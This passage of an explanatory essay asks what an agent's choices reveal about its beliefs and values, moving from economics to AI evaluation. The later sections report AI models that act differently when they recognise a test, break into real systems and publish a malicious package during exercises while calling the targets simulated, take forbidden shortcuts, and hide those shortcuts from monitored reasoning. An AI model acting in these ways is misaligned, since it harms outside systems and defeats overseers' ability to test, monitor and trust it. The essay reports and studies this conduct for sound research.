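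Canen and Song checked their method against the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field airport until 2014. They used older data to predict how the repeal would change the share of 81 affected routes that each airline served, and compared the results with the 2015 figures. In a 2009 study, Ciliberto and Tamer had reported only the largest increase consistent with their model.

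| Airline | Prediction, linear model | Prediction, flexible model | Largest increase in the 2009 study | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | −3 | 13 | 46 | −4 |
| Delta | −2 | 17 | 50 | 46 |
| Southwest | 51 | 45 | 47 | 47 |
| United | −1 | 4 | 15 | 0 |

Both of Canen and Song's models were close for Southwest and United but badly wrong for Delta. Canen and Song suggest that Delta may have changed in the meantime, since it had taken over Northwest Airlines, or that the error may come from how the data define a route. The 2009 limits were safer but much less informative. They allowed an increase of nearly half the routes for both American and Delta, but only Delta's increase occurred.

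## Preferences that no choice can express

Some preferences would stay hidden even from an observer who could offer an agent every possible choice. They concern outcomes the agent receives without choosing, acts that nobody could perform, and what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Whether Hugo would start a price war is also unknown, but anyone could find out by opening a café on his street.

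### Outcomes imposed without a choice

Suppose a woman takes cake whenever she can have either cake or a painful death. Köszegi and Rabin point out that her choices don't logically show which of the two she would rather have somebody impose on her. They write u(x | M) for her utility from getting x when M is the set of outcomes open to her, and suppose that

u(cake | {cake, death}) > u(death | {cake, death}), but u(death | {death}) > u(cake | {cake}).

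The table gives invented utilities for a woman like this and for an ordinary person.

| What she gets | What she could have had | Ordinary person | Köszegi and Rabin's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Cake or death | 1 | 1 |
| Death | Cake or death | 0 | 0 |
| Cake | Only cake | 1 | 2 |
| Death | Only death | 0 | 3 |

Both women's choices depend only on the first two rows, which are the same for each of them, so both always choose cake. A planner who decides for them needs the last two rows, and would do best to give the ordinary person cake and the other woman death.

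The observer cannot learn the last two rows by offering a choice between a menu containing only cake and one containing only death. Köszegi and Rabin assume that M contains every outcome the woman in the example could have reached at any stage. She can still reach both outcomes while she is choosing between the menus, so the first two rows apply and she picks the menu with cake. The same is true of any longer series of choices. If only the final menu mattered to her, she would pick the one with death, because 3 is more than 2. A choice between menus can reveal some preferences, as when a dieter books a table at a restaurant without desserts and so shows that she would rather not have cake on the menu.

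The example proves that even if we know someone is rational and have a complete record of her choices, we can't deduce which imposed outcome is better for her. It gives no reason to think that anybody has such a preference. Köszegi and Rabin use it to show that ordinary welfare economics already relies on assumptions that choices can't test. When economists see someone choose blueberries over huckleberries and conclude that a planner should hand out blueberries, they assume that having to choose doesn't affect the person's ranking. Köszegi and Rabin conclude that economists can't reject theories of mistakes just for needing untestable assumptions too. They are right, but some untestable assumptions are much easier to believe than others. Almost everyone would accept without evidence that a person who always avoids a painful death doesn't want one imposed on her.

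The assumption is less safe in everyday cases. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences can depend on how a choice is made and who makes it. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put him in the most comfortable chair but won't take it himself. If he always chooses his own seat, his choices rank that chair below a less comfortable one. The dispositional account of preference doesn't help with this case or with Ana's hope for a tram line past her door.

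Some economists would reply that preferences of this kind don't matter. On one view that Köszegi and Rabin describe, welfare analysis should work out which institutions people would agree to, and a preference that nobody ever expresses can't affect an agreement. But a host who wants to please his guest needs to know which chair the guest would enjoy, and a planner who wants to respect people's values needs to know about such preferences too.

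An observer could also learn about these preferences from behaviour other than choices. The guest may smile when the host seats him, and someone facing an execution she can't prevent may scream. The cake example therefore doesn't show that such preferences are hidden from an observer who uses all of a person's behaviour. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) describe outcomes by the sensations they produce, such as guilt or pride, and measure welfare by combining choices with people's reports of their own well-being. The reports provide evidence about outcomes that people didn't choose, but the observer has to trust them, and a guest who leaves the best chair out of politeness may not admit that he wanted it.

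### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem requires an agent's ranking to include *constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state. Some are easy to offer, such as paying Clara 40 whatever the weather. Others are impossible to offer because their consequence could not occur in some states.

Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, find the difficulty in Savage's own omelette example. John's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he must decide what to do with a sixth egg that may be rotten.

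| Act | If the egg is good | If the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage's proof needs a constant act for every consequence in the table. One of these acts would have to give John an omelette made from six good eggs even when the sixth is rotten. In another of Savage's examples, Jane buys either a tennis racquet or a bathing suit before a picnic, without knowing where the picnic will be. A bathing suit is worth more near water, so Savage described the consequences as experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends. A constant act would then have to give Jane that swim even at a picnic with no water nearby.

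We could replace each consequence with a sum of money that John considers equally good. Gaifman and Liu object that it isn't clear what this means for someone who has to finish making an omelette. They add that the theory was attractive because it could evaluate things other than money.

*A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) shows that such acts appear whenever we list all the possible states. A state here is a complete list of what each action would lead to. In the paper's example, a person can own a firm or not, and receives either $100 or nothing.

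| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

There are 16 ways to assign $100 or nothing to the four states, and Savage's theorem requires the person to rank all of them. Schipper calls an act *incoherent* if it gives a consequence that no action could produce in that state. A coherent act has to pay $100 in state 1 and nothing in state 4, so only four of the 16 are coherent. Two of these are owning the firm and not owning it. The other two are contracts that make ownership depend on the state, and one pays $100 in both middle states while the other pays nothing in either. Both constant acts are incoherent. Always paying $100 is impossible because no action pays it in state 4, and always paying nothing is impossible because every action pays $100 in state 1. Aumann complained to Savage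 in 1971 about acts such as "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise".

The four coherent acts allow six comparisons, which reveal very little. If the person prefers more money to less, choosing between owning and not owning shows whether she thinks state 2 or state 3 is more likely. The other five comparisons show at most whether she treats either of these states as impossible. None of the six shows how likely she thinks states 1 and 4 are.

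Adding a third action, such as accepting the observer's promise of $100 whatever happens, doesn't remove the problem. With three actions there are eight states, including one in which the observer breaks the promise and every action pays nothing.

### Three ways to handle incoherent acts

Schipper describes three ways to deal with incoherent acts and argues that each limits what an observer can learn about beliefs from choices. One is to leave out the states that make some acts incoherent, here states 1 and 4. All the remaining acts are then coherent, but the observer has assumed, without evidence from the person's behaviour, that she considers the missing states impossible.

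Schipper uses an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg to show how much this can matter. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are green or blue in unknown proportions, and one ball is drawn. Suppose someone would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is green, but would rather win $100 if it is green or blue than if it is red or blue. If red, green and blue are the only states, no probabilities fit these choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than green and the second requires the opposite. Economists often take such choices as evidence against expected utility.

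Suppose she believes that there are 30 balls of each colour and one brown ball. She also suspects that if the brown ball comes up, the experimenter will pay the bets on "red" and on "green or blue" but not the other two. The bets on red and green are then worth about $34 and $33, and those on "red or blue" and "green or blue" about $66 and $67, so her choices maximise expected value after all. This suspicion is rather contrived, but the observer could test it by raising the prize for green to $104. The bet on green would then be worth slightly more than the bet on red, so she should switch. If she doesn't, the observer must attribute a larger suspicion to her or explain her choices another way.

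The observer can instead keep every state and offer only coherent acts. The observer then can't learn anything about states in which all actions have the same consequence. An agent who maximises expected utility will choose the same way whatever probability it gives those states, so this gap doesn't affect predictions of its choices. But it can affect predictions for agents who follow other rules. Under *maxmin expected utility*, an agent considers several probability distributions and judges each act by its lowest expected value across them.

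In Schipper's example, act a pays $132, $0 or −$36 in three states, and act b pays $36, $60 or −$36. The agent considers two probability distributions over the states, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). It compares the acts by their lowest expected value, which is $24 for a and $20 for b, so it chooses a. Both acts lose $36 in the third state, so an observer might leave that state out and rescale the other probabilities. The lowest expected values would then be $44 for a and $48 for b, and the observer would wrongly predict b.

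The observer could also offer incoherent acts as they are. Schipper notes that people sign contradictory contracts and sometimes end up in court over them. But someone who signs a contract promising $100 in a state where nothing pays $100 must guess what a court would award, so her choice depends on that guess as well as on how likely she thinks the state is.

These problems are fairly small when the consequences are sums of money. If Clara trusts the observer to pay, the observer can offer her 40 in any weather and only has to assume that she ignores the chance of a broken promise. Her trust doesn't help when the consequences are swims or omelettes instead of money.

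### Making do with two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's main axioms but prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent prefers one to the other. The two acts could be giving John $20 and giving him nothing.

1. The observer offers John bets that pay $20 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. His ranking of these bets gives his probabilities, as in Savage's proof.
2. For any other act that John ranks between $20 and nothing, the observer looks for a bet that he considers equally good. The probability of winning that bet is the act's utility, on a scale where nothing has utility 0 and $20 has utility 1.

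If John is indifferent between breaking the egg into the bowl and a bet that he gives a 60 per cent chance of winning, then that act has a utility of 0.6. The observer never has to ask him about a perfect omelette containing a rotten egg. A similar comparison gives the utility of acts that he ranks above $20 or below nothing. The theorem covers acts with finitely many possible consequences, which Gaifman and Liu argue are enough for a theory of human decisions.

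This is an improvement, but it doesn't remove every imaginary act. John still has to rank mixtures such as getting the omelette if the egg is good and $20 if it is rotten. In Schipper's example of the firm, even two constant acts are too many, because neither is coherent. The $20 must also be worth the same to John in every state. That is plausible when the states differ only in whether an egg is rotten, but it isn't true of Clara in the rainy model or of Mr Smith, so the method would give the wrong beliefs for them.

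### Caring about what would have happened

No act is constant if an agent cares about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a doctor can give each patient a new drug or the standard treatment. Koch and colleagues write y₁ for whether the patient would survive with the drug and y₀ for whether they would survive with the standard treatment. A standard utility depends on the treatment given and its result, while a *counterfactual utility* ũ(d; y₀, y₁) depends on the treatment d and both results, including the one that never happens. If the doctor's outcomes include what would have happened under the other treatment, no policy can give every patient the same outcome.

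A doctor who takes "do no harm" seriously might give a death that the drug causes twice the weight of a death that it prevents. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil object by applying such weights to Russian roulette. If the results of the two guns are independent, a player with these weights would choose a gun that kills one time in six over one that kills one time in seven. Koch and colleagues reply that advice that is absurd in this setting can be sensible in another. The judge who had to choose between release and bail faced exactly the same numbers, and it seemed reasonable for her to give more weight to rearrests that bail caused.

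Another objection is that counterfactual utilities can lead to cycles. Suppose someone wants to win more than the option she turned down would have paid. She chooses between pairs of the following independent lotteries, each paying one of three amounts with equal probability.

| Lottery | Possible payments |
|---|---|
| a | 2, 4 or 9 |
| b | 1, 6 or 8 |
| c | 3, 5 or 7 |

Lottery a pays more than b five times in nine, b pays more than c five times in nine, and c pays more than a five times in nine. An agent who picks whichever lottery is more likely to pay more therefore chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, so no ranking of the three lotteries fits her choices.

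Koch and colleagues answer that she isn't ranking lotteries alone. Getting a when she could have had b is different from getting a when she could have had c, and a ranking of these fuller descriptions contains no cycle. They prove that such a ranking maximises the expected value of some counterfactual utility exactly when it satisfies four standard axioms:

- The agent can compare any two descriptions.
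- Its ranking contains no cycles.
- If it prefers p to q, it also prefers a chance of p to the same chance of q when the rest of the probability goes to the same third option.
- Small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference.

The utility is then unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If the agent is also indifferent to the results of actions it didn't take, a standard utility represents the ranking.

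The cycle disappears, but the observer now needs comparisons that are much harder to arrange. To get a unique utility, Koch and colleagues require the agent to rank policies applied to different populations. Some real choices involve this, such as when a government can afford a programme in only one of two cities. But to complete the ranking, the agent must also compare, for example, a population in which everyone would survive either treatment with one in which the drug would kill everyone.

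Treatment choices within one known population don't fully determine a doctor's utility, because adding the same amount to the utility of both treatments for a given kind of patient doesn't change which policy is best. For example, two doctors' utilities might differ only by such an amount for patients who would survive only with the standard treatment, and both doctors would still favour the same policy.

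| | Gives the drug and the patient dies | Gives the standard treatment and the patient survives |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who feels guilt | −2 | 0 |
| Doctor who takes pride | 0 | 2 |

Both doctors lose 2 by giving the drug. If their other utilities are the same, they will choose the same treatment for every patient, even if they can tell which patients the drug would kill. Suppose both have a utility of 0 for patients who would survive either way. The doctor who takes pride would then prefer patients who need her to choose correctly, while the doctor who feels guilt would have no preference. A choice between hospital wards might reveal this difference, though the patients on the other ward would still exist, and the doctor choosing might care about them too.

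Concern for missed outcomes may also show up in choices in other ways. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a puzzle devised by Maurice Allais, most people preferred $3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000. But most also preferred a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. No utility that depends only on the money received fits both choices, because the second pair is the first with all the chances divided by four. Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret can fit both. With the strength of regret in their example, however, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000 feels as bad as losing about $8,100. That is a lot of regret, and economists have other explanations for these choices, so they are only weak evidence that people care about what they missed.

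### When the unseen outcomes cancel out

If the judge who weighed release against bail gives equal weight to a rearrest that bail causes and one that it prevents, she only needs to know the difference between the number prevented and the number caused. That difference is one rearrest in every 42 cases, however many bail causes.

Her utility is then *additive*, meaning it is a sum of separate terms, one for each action's outcome. Koch and colleagues build on an earlier proof by two of the three researchers, which shows that additive utilities are the only ones whose expected value we can always calculate from data on outcomes under each action. The 2026 paper gives the corresponding axiom, which is indifference to how the outcomes of different actions are correlated. An agent that satisfies this axiom and the four standard ones has an additive utility, though it may still care about the outcomes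 of actions it didn't take.

In this result, "identified" means that someone who already knows the utility can calculate which policy it favours, not that an observer can infer the utility from choices. When there are only two actions, every additive utility equals a standard utility plus an amount that doesn't depend on the action, so in any one population an agent with an additive utility chooses exactly like an agent that cares only about what actually happens. An extreme case is ũ = y₀ + y₁. A doctor with this utility cares only about how many of the two treatments her patients would survive, so she is indifferent between all policies.

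With three actions, an additive concern for missed outcomes can affect choices. Koch and colleagues describe an agent that values option a at 1 if option c would have failed and at 0 otherwise. It values option b at 1 if b succeeds, which happens half the time, so b is worth 0.5 on average. If c would have failed three times in four, a is worth 0.75 and the agent chooses a. If c would have failed only one time in four, a is worth 0.25 and the agent chooses b. An observer who ignored c because the agent never took it would think that the agent had changed its mind.

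### What an AI believes about fairness

An agent that cares about unseen outcomes needs beliefs about them, so an observer has to know those beliefs as well as the agent's values. Bellot and colleagues ask what an AI's behaviour reveals about whether it thinks its decisions are fair or harmful. They again assume the AI is grounded in the setting where the observer has watched it.

The *counterfactual fairness gap* for people in one group, say group A, is the AI's expected utility if those people had belonged to group B, minus its expected utility for them as they are, with the same decision in both cases. If utility is on a scale from 0 to 1 and the expected utility for people in group A is m, then by Theorem 5 the gap can be anything from −m to 1 − m.

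Suppose a treatment works for 70 per cent of patients in group A. The record doesn't show how these patients would have fared in group B, so the AI might believe that none of them would have recovered there, or that all of them would. The gap can therefore be anywhere between −0.7 and 0.3. Whatever the recovery rate, the range has a width of 1 and includes zero, so an observer can never tell from such a record whether the AI considers its decision unfair or nearly fair.

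Bellot and colleagues describe an AI as "intending" to be fair if this gap is always zero, but the term seems misleading. Because the decision is held fixed, the gap measures what the AI believes about how group membership affects the result. An AI that correctly believes a treatment works less well for one group could have a large gap without intending anything unfair. If the AI gives the groups different treatments, the observer can see that directly.

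An experiment that changed people's group could reveal the gap. Suppose half the patients are in group A and half in group B, where the treatment works for 60 per cent. If everyone were moved to group B and the treatment then worked for 55 per cent of all patients, the original members of group B would account for 30 of those 55 percentage points. The other 25 would come from the original members of group A, so half of them would recover, and the gap would be 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Researchers cannot change a patient's ethnic origin. They could change the ethnic origin recorded on a form, but that would show how the AI responds to the form, not how it thinks the patient would have fared.

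Bellot and colleagues can narrow the range for a different measure, which compares putting everyone in group B with putting everyone in group A while holding other circumstances fixed. With the same recovery rates and no other circumstances, this difference lies between −0.55 and 0.45, instead of anywhere from −1 to 1. This range also always includes zero, because the shares of the two groups can't add up to more than one.

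### What an AI believes about harm

Bellot and colleagues define the harm of an action as the probability that it fails in a case where the alternative would have succeeded. Let p be the success rate of the chosen action and q that of the alternative. Theorem 6, as printed, bounds the AI's belief about harm between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). These are the bounds on the probability that both actions would succeed, so the theorem gives the wrong formula for harm as the paper defines it.

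If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the printed limits are 0.7 and 0.8. But the chosen action fails in only 10 per cent of cases, so it can't do harm in more than 10 per cent. The correct limits are

max(0, q − p) ≤ harm ≤ min(q, 1 − p).

The upper limit holds because the choice harms only people whom the chosen action fails and the alternative would have helped. The lower limit holds because, if the alternative would help more people than the chosen action does, the choice must harm at least as many people as the difference. With these success rates, harm lies between 0 and 0.1. It is 0 if the chosen action helps everyone the alternative would have helped, and 0.1 if the alternative would have helped everyone the chosen action fails.

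For the medical AI in its original hospital, p is 0.6 and q is 0.4, and both formulas happen to give the range 0 to 0.4. Treatment 1 harms patients of kind 3, who are 20 per cent of the total, but neither the AI nor the observer can learn this from the recovery rates.

The corrected limits can be enough to predict the choice of an agent that gives extra weight to harm. Suppose an AI has to choose between treatments that cure 90 and 80 of every 100 patients. If the better treatment harms h patients, by failing to cure people the other would have cured, it must help h + 10 whom the other would not have cured. If the AI gives each harmed patient 1.5 times the weight of each helped patient, it prefers the better treatment for every possible h, because h can't exceed 10. If it gives each harmed patient three times the weight, it prefers the better treatment only when it believes that h is less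 than 5. An observer who knows that the weight is three still can't predict the choice, and one who sees the AI choose the better treatment can't tell whether it gives harm little weight or believes that little harm occurs.

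## AI systems that can tell a test from real use

A hospital can use simulated patients to test what the medical AI will prescribe once every patient takes the second drug. Suppose the simulated patients all have ages ending in 0 or 5, and the AI prescribes more cautiously when it sees a run of such ages. The hospital then has an accurate record of how the AI treats patients with round ages, but testing it on another ten thousand of them won't show what it does on the ward. The AI's record depends partly on the test, unlike Ana's, which depends on her and the weather, and watching her doesn't change the weather.

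### What a passed test identifies

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats the testing of AI systems as an identification problem. An *evaluation regime* is a fixed testing procedure that can produce only finitely many exchanges between tester and agent. An agent is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on anything that carries information about whether the procedure is running. This covers both a model that behaves well in tests in order to do something else later and one that works well only with the formats common in tests, so the agent doesn't need to have a concept of a test. A hypothesis about the agent is *verifiable* if the test results would identify it.

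The theorem has three assumptions.

1. The tester sees behaviour only in a finite set of exchanges.
2. The hypotheses include agents that respond to signs of a test.
3. Two of the hypotheses agree on everything in the test and differ outside it.

It concludes that no test of this kind can distinguish those two hypotheses. The proof multiplies the probabilities of each step in an exchange, which are the same under both. This is the same argument as the one about the two Anas, and the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't use the second assumption, but that assumption explains why the tester can't solve the problem by adding the exchanges that matter most to the test. Adding them could help if the agent ignored signs of a test, but while those signs remain, an evaluation-aware agent can respond differently to the same question on the ward.

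Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that must cross a grid without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always line the bridge in the test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. Another prefers short routes and takes a risky shortcut wherever it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 simulated test runs each, the first failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In real use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent. A third agent doesn't prefer short routes, but it needs the guardrails to find its way and fails without them.

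Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that a real system can behave this way. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that good behaviour in a test is a sign of deception, or that tests are useless. A failed test still counts against every hypothesis under which the agent doesn't fail. An observer with other grounds for ruling out agents that respond to signs of a test would have fewer hypotheses left to tell apart.

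### Making the test look like real use

A tester can also try to remove the signs. Let R be the setting (test or real use, each equally likely), Z what the agent observes, and I(Z; R) the information that Z carries about R, measured in natural units. Santos-Grueiro shows that the total variation distance V between the agent's behaviour in the two settings satisfies

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)).

If the guardrails are the only difference between the settings, I(Z; R) is about 0.22 and V is at most 0.66. A simpler argument lowers this limit to 0.5, because the agent's behaviour can't differ between the settings more than its observations do, and the guardrails appear in all the test layouts and half the real ones. The second agent's failure rate differed by 0.48 between the settings, just under this limit. When the agent can always tell the settings apart, I(Z; R) is about 0.69 and the formula gives 1.18,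 which doesn't limit V.

Suppose the hospital gives its simulated patients realistic ages, so that the cue the AI responds to appears in 51 per cent of tests and 50 per cent of real cases. If the AI has no other cue, no action can be more than one percentage point more common on the ward than in the test. The hospital could then use the test to predict the AI's prescriptions without knowing how the AI ranks its actions. But this requires knowing every cue the AI could use, including ones that no person would notice, and a difference of one percentage point is still large if the action is fatal.

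### Models that took the internet for a simulation

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

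In July, Anthropic reported three of the incidents and attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and said it should not have based such strong claims about a model's beliefs on the model's own statements.

If a model values finishing the exercise at 1 and harming a real system at −c, and thinks the target is real with probability r, it goes ahead when rc is less than 1. A careful model that wrongly thinks the target is almost certainly fake, with c = 20 and r = 0.02, goes ahead. So does a reckless model that knows the target is real, with c = 0.4 and r = 1. In both cases rc is 0.4, and we can infer from the model's behaviour only that rc is below 1. Clara's bets on the weather were ambiguous in the same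 way.

Anthropic tried to separate the two by rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original record with altered evidence. In reruns that began when the model was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger signs of a real system raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of reruns either way. When a line of output showed explicitly that the system was on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

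Since the model stopped when it was told the target was real, c seems to be above 1. How far above depends on what probability the model meant by "might be real". When asked for a figure, Mythos 5 gave 5 per cent, then lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent when the questioner asked why it was going ahead. If 5 per cent was its honest estimate, c could be anything up to 20, and a mistaken belief explains most of what happened. If it really thought the probability was 80 per cent, c is below 1.25 and the model was reckless.

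Other results make the honest reading harder to accept. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly judged the evidence to be real for only 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the copies had to say whether the evidence was real, while the original often ignored that question. But the original called the evidence simulated 72 per cent of the time, so for at least half of all the evidence, it must have said "simulated" where its copies said "real".

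Mythos 5's stated beliefs also changed with its plans. Shortly after it decided to publish the package, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions. Some 180 actions later, it did so in about 15 per cent. This is fairly close to Zambrano's seemingly absurd example of the man with the umbrella, whose beliefs followed his own actions. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever justified carrying on. An observer can't cleanly separate the beliefs and wants behind such an agent's behaviour, because its wants influence its beliefs.

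Habit may have mattered as well. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns when it came right before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model also recognised a real company and stopped by itself. But in reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so an observer who had only the original record would have overestimated its caution.

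Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to real systems. That caution is justified, because a model that harms only simulated targets would produce the same results.

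### Rule-breaking in matched situations

Other researchers try to make tests realistic and to vary one thing at a time. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten language models seven office tasks on a simulated computer. In one task, a cloud service is about to run short of money. The agent can scale services down and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight variants, and each model attempted each variant three times, for a total of 210 attempts per variant across all models and tasks.

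| Variant | Attempts in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline with monitoring | 6 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential stakes | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

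Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

In the baseline, the official route is open and an agent can finish the task while obeying the rule, so its choice doesn't show which it would give up. When the route is blocked, the agent has to break the rule or leave the task unfinished, and the share of shortcuts rises from 1.9 to 17.6 per cent. When credits ran short, GLM-5.1 took 500 from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. The researchers caution that the size of the effect is specific to how these tasks block the route.

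The two variants that permit the shortcut differ only in whether it helps with the task. The count is 17 when it helps and 1 when it doesn't. This is good evidence that the agents took shortcuts because the shortcuts were useful for the task. It is weaker evidence about what the agents want, because a habit learned from tasks where shortcuts helped could produce the same pattern. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their benchmark records behaviour, not underlying goals.

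They found clear signs that the model suspected a test in only 11 transcripts, and in 10 of these it didn't take the shortcut. One Gemini model wrote that breaking the policy would mean failing an alignment test. The search could not detect unwritten suspicions. The monitoring result has a similar limitation, because models that ignore monitoring and models that always assume they are watched would each behave much the same in both variants.

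### Whether a model pursues the goal it was given

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model pursues a known goal. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, with layouts ranging from no walls to a full maze. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to quirks of the layout.

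When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. These moves alone don't show whether the model wanted the key, believed the key would be useful or, as Arghal and colleagues suggest, associates keys with progress in games.

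The model may also make a wrong move because it represents the grid incorrectly. To check, the researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate network that predicts what is in each square from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. The probe classified roughly 70 per cent of squares correctly. On average, 57.9 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the probe's predictions.

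This supports the idea that many errors came from mistaken beliefs, but less strongly than it might appear from the figure. Even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal when there are few walls. The model's moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded one (about 87 per cent against 82.5 per cent). Arghal and colleagues think this is because the decoded maps are blurred and the team had to pick a single location each for the agent and the goal.

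### What a model writes about its reasons

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and they can also answer an observer's questions. The reasoning and answers are useful evidence, but they are also behaviour that training or an audience can change. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 that its answer was a private note, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13 to 27 per cent. Its reasoning was also persuasive enough that an automated monitor reading it would have missed the incident.

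Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run, not part of any released model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

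If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. The number mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so an observer who relied on the reasoning would have thought the model was becoming less inclined to take shortcuts. The penalty probably caused the omissions, because in a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

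Written reasoning can still influence what a model does. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports an experiment in which researchers interrupted GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time if the probability was 0.95 or more. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases. But the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, which means that much of the later text can't have been how it reached the decision. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction.

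### Looking inside

The same study estimates a model's beliefs with probes and combines them with estimates of its values to measure how well its actions fit both. Under these estimates, the *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best action minus that of the action the model took. For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to a state where going up is worth 1 and going left is worth 0, and 0.2 to a state where the values are reversed. Going up has an expected value of 0.8 and going left 0.2, so a model that goes left has a gap of 0.6.

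Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 before the model reasoned and 0.268 afterwards, so its actions fitted its decoded beliefs better after reasoning. However, those beliefs also became less certain. In states not seen in training, the probe found the model's exact location on the grid 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards.

However, decoding beliefs helps with only one of the two unknowns, because the gap also depends on the estimated values, which the researchers inferred from the model's actions using the Boltzmann model. The values fitted before reasoning predicted 29.2 per cent of actions in new states, and those fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2 per cent, while guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent. If we were free to choose the values, we could make the gap zero by assuming that the model prefers exactly the actions it takes,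 as with the greedy planner.

Santos-Grueiro suggests using internal states to get around the theorem. Two agents that act alike in a test can still be told apart if their internal states differ during it, but that difference doesn't show which agent has which preferences. On the grid with lava, the agent that prefers shortcuts and the agent that needs guardrails to find its way must both keep track of guardrails, so finding that information in an agent's activations wouldn't distinguish them.

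An observer would have to change the agent's internal estimate of the guardrails during a test and see whether it heads for the shortcut or gets lost. This would show what the agent does without guardrails while the test still looked like a test. Current methods often fail to change the estimate. In the study of the belief–action gap, the researchers could decode how decided the model was from one stretch of its activations. But pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as pushing in a random direction. Replacing the whole stretch with activations from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases. The researchers note that these failures don't show that the model wasn't using the information.

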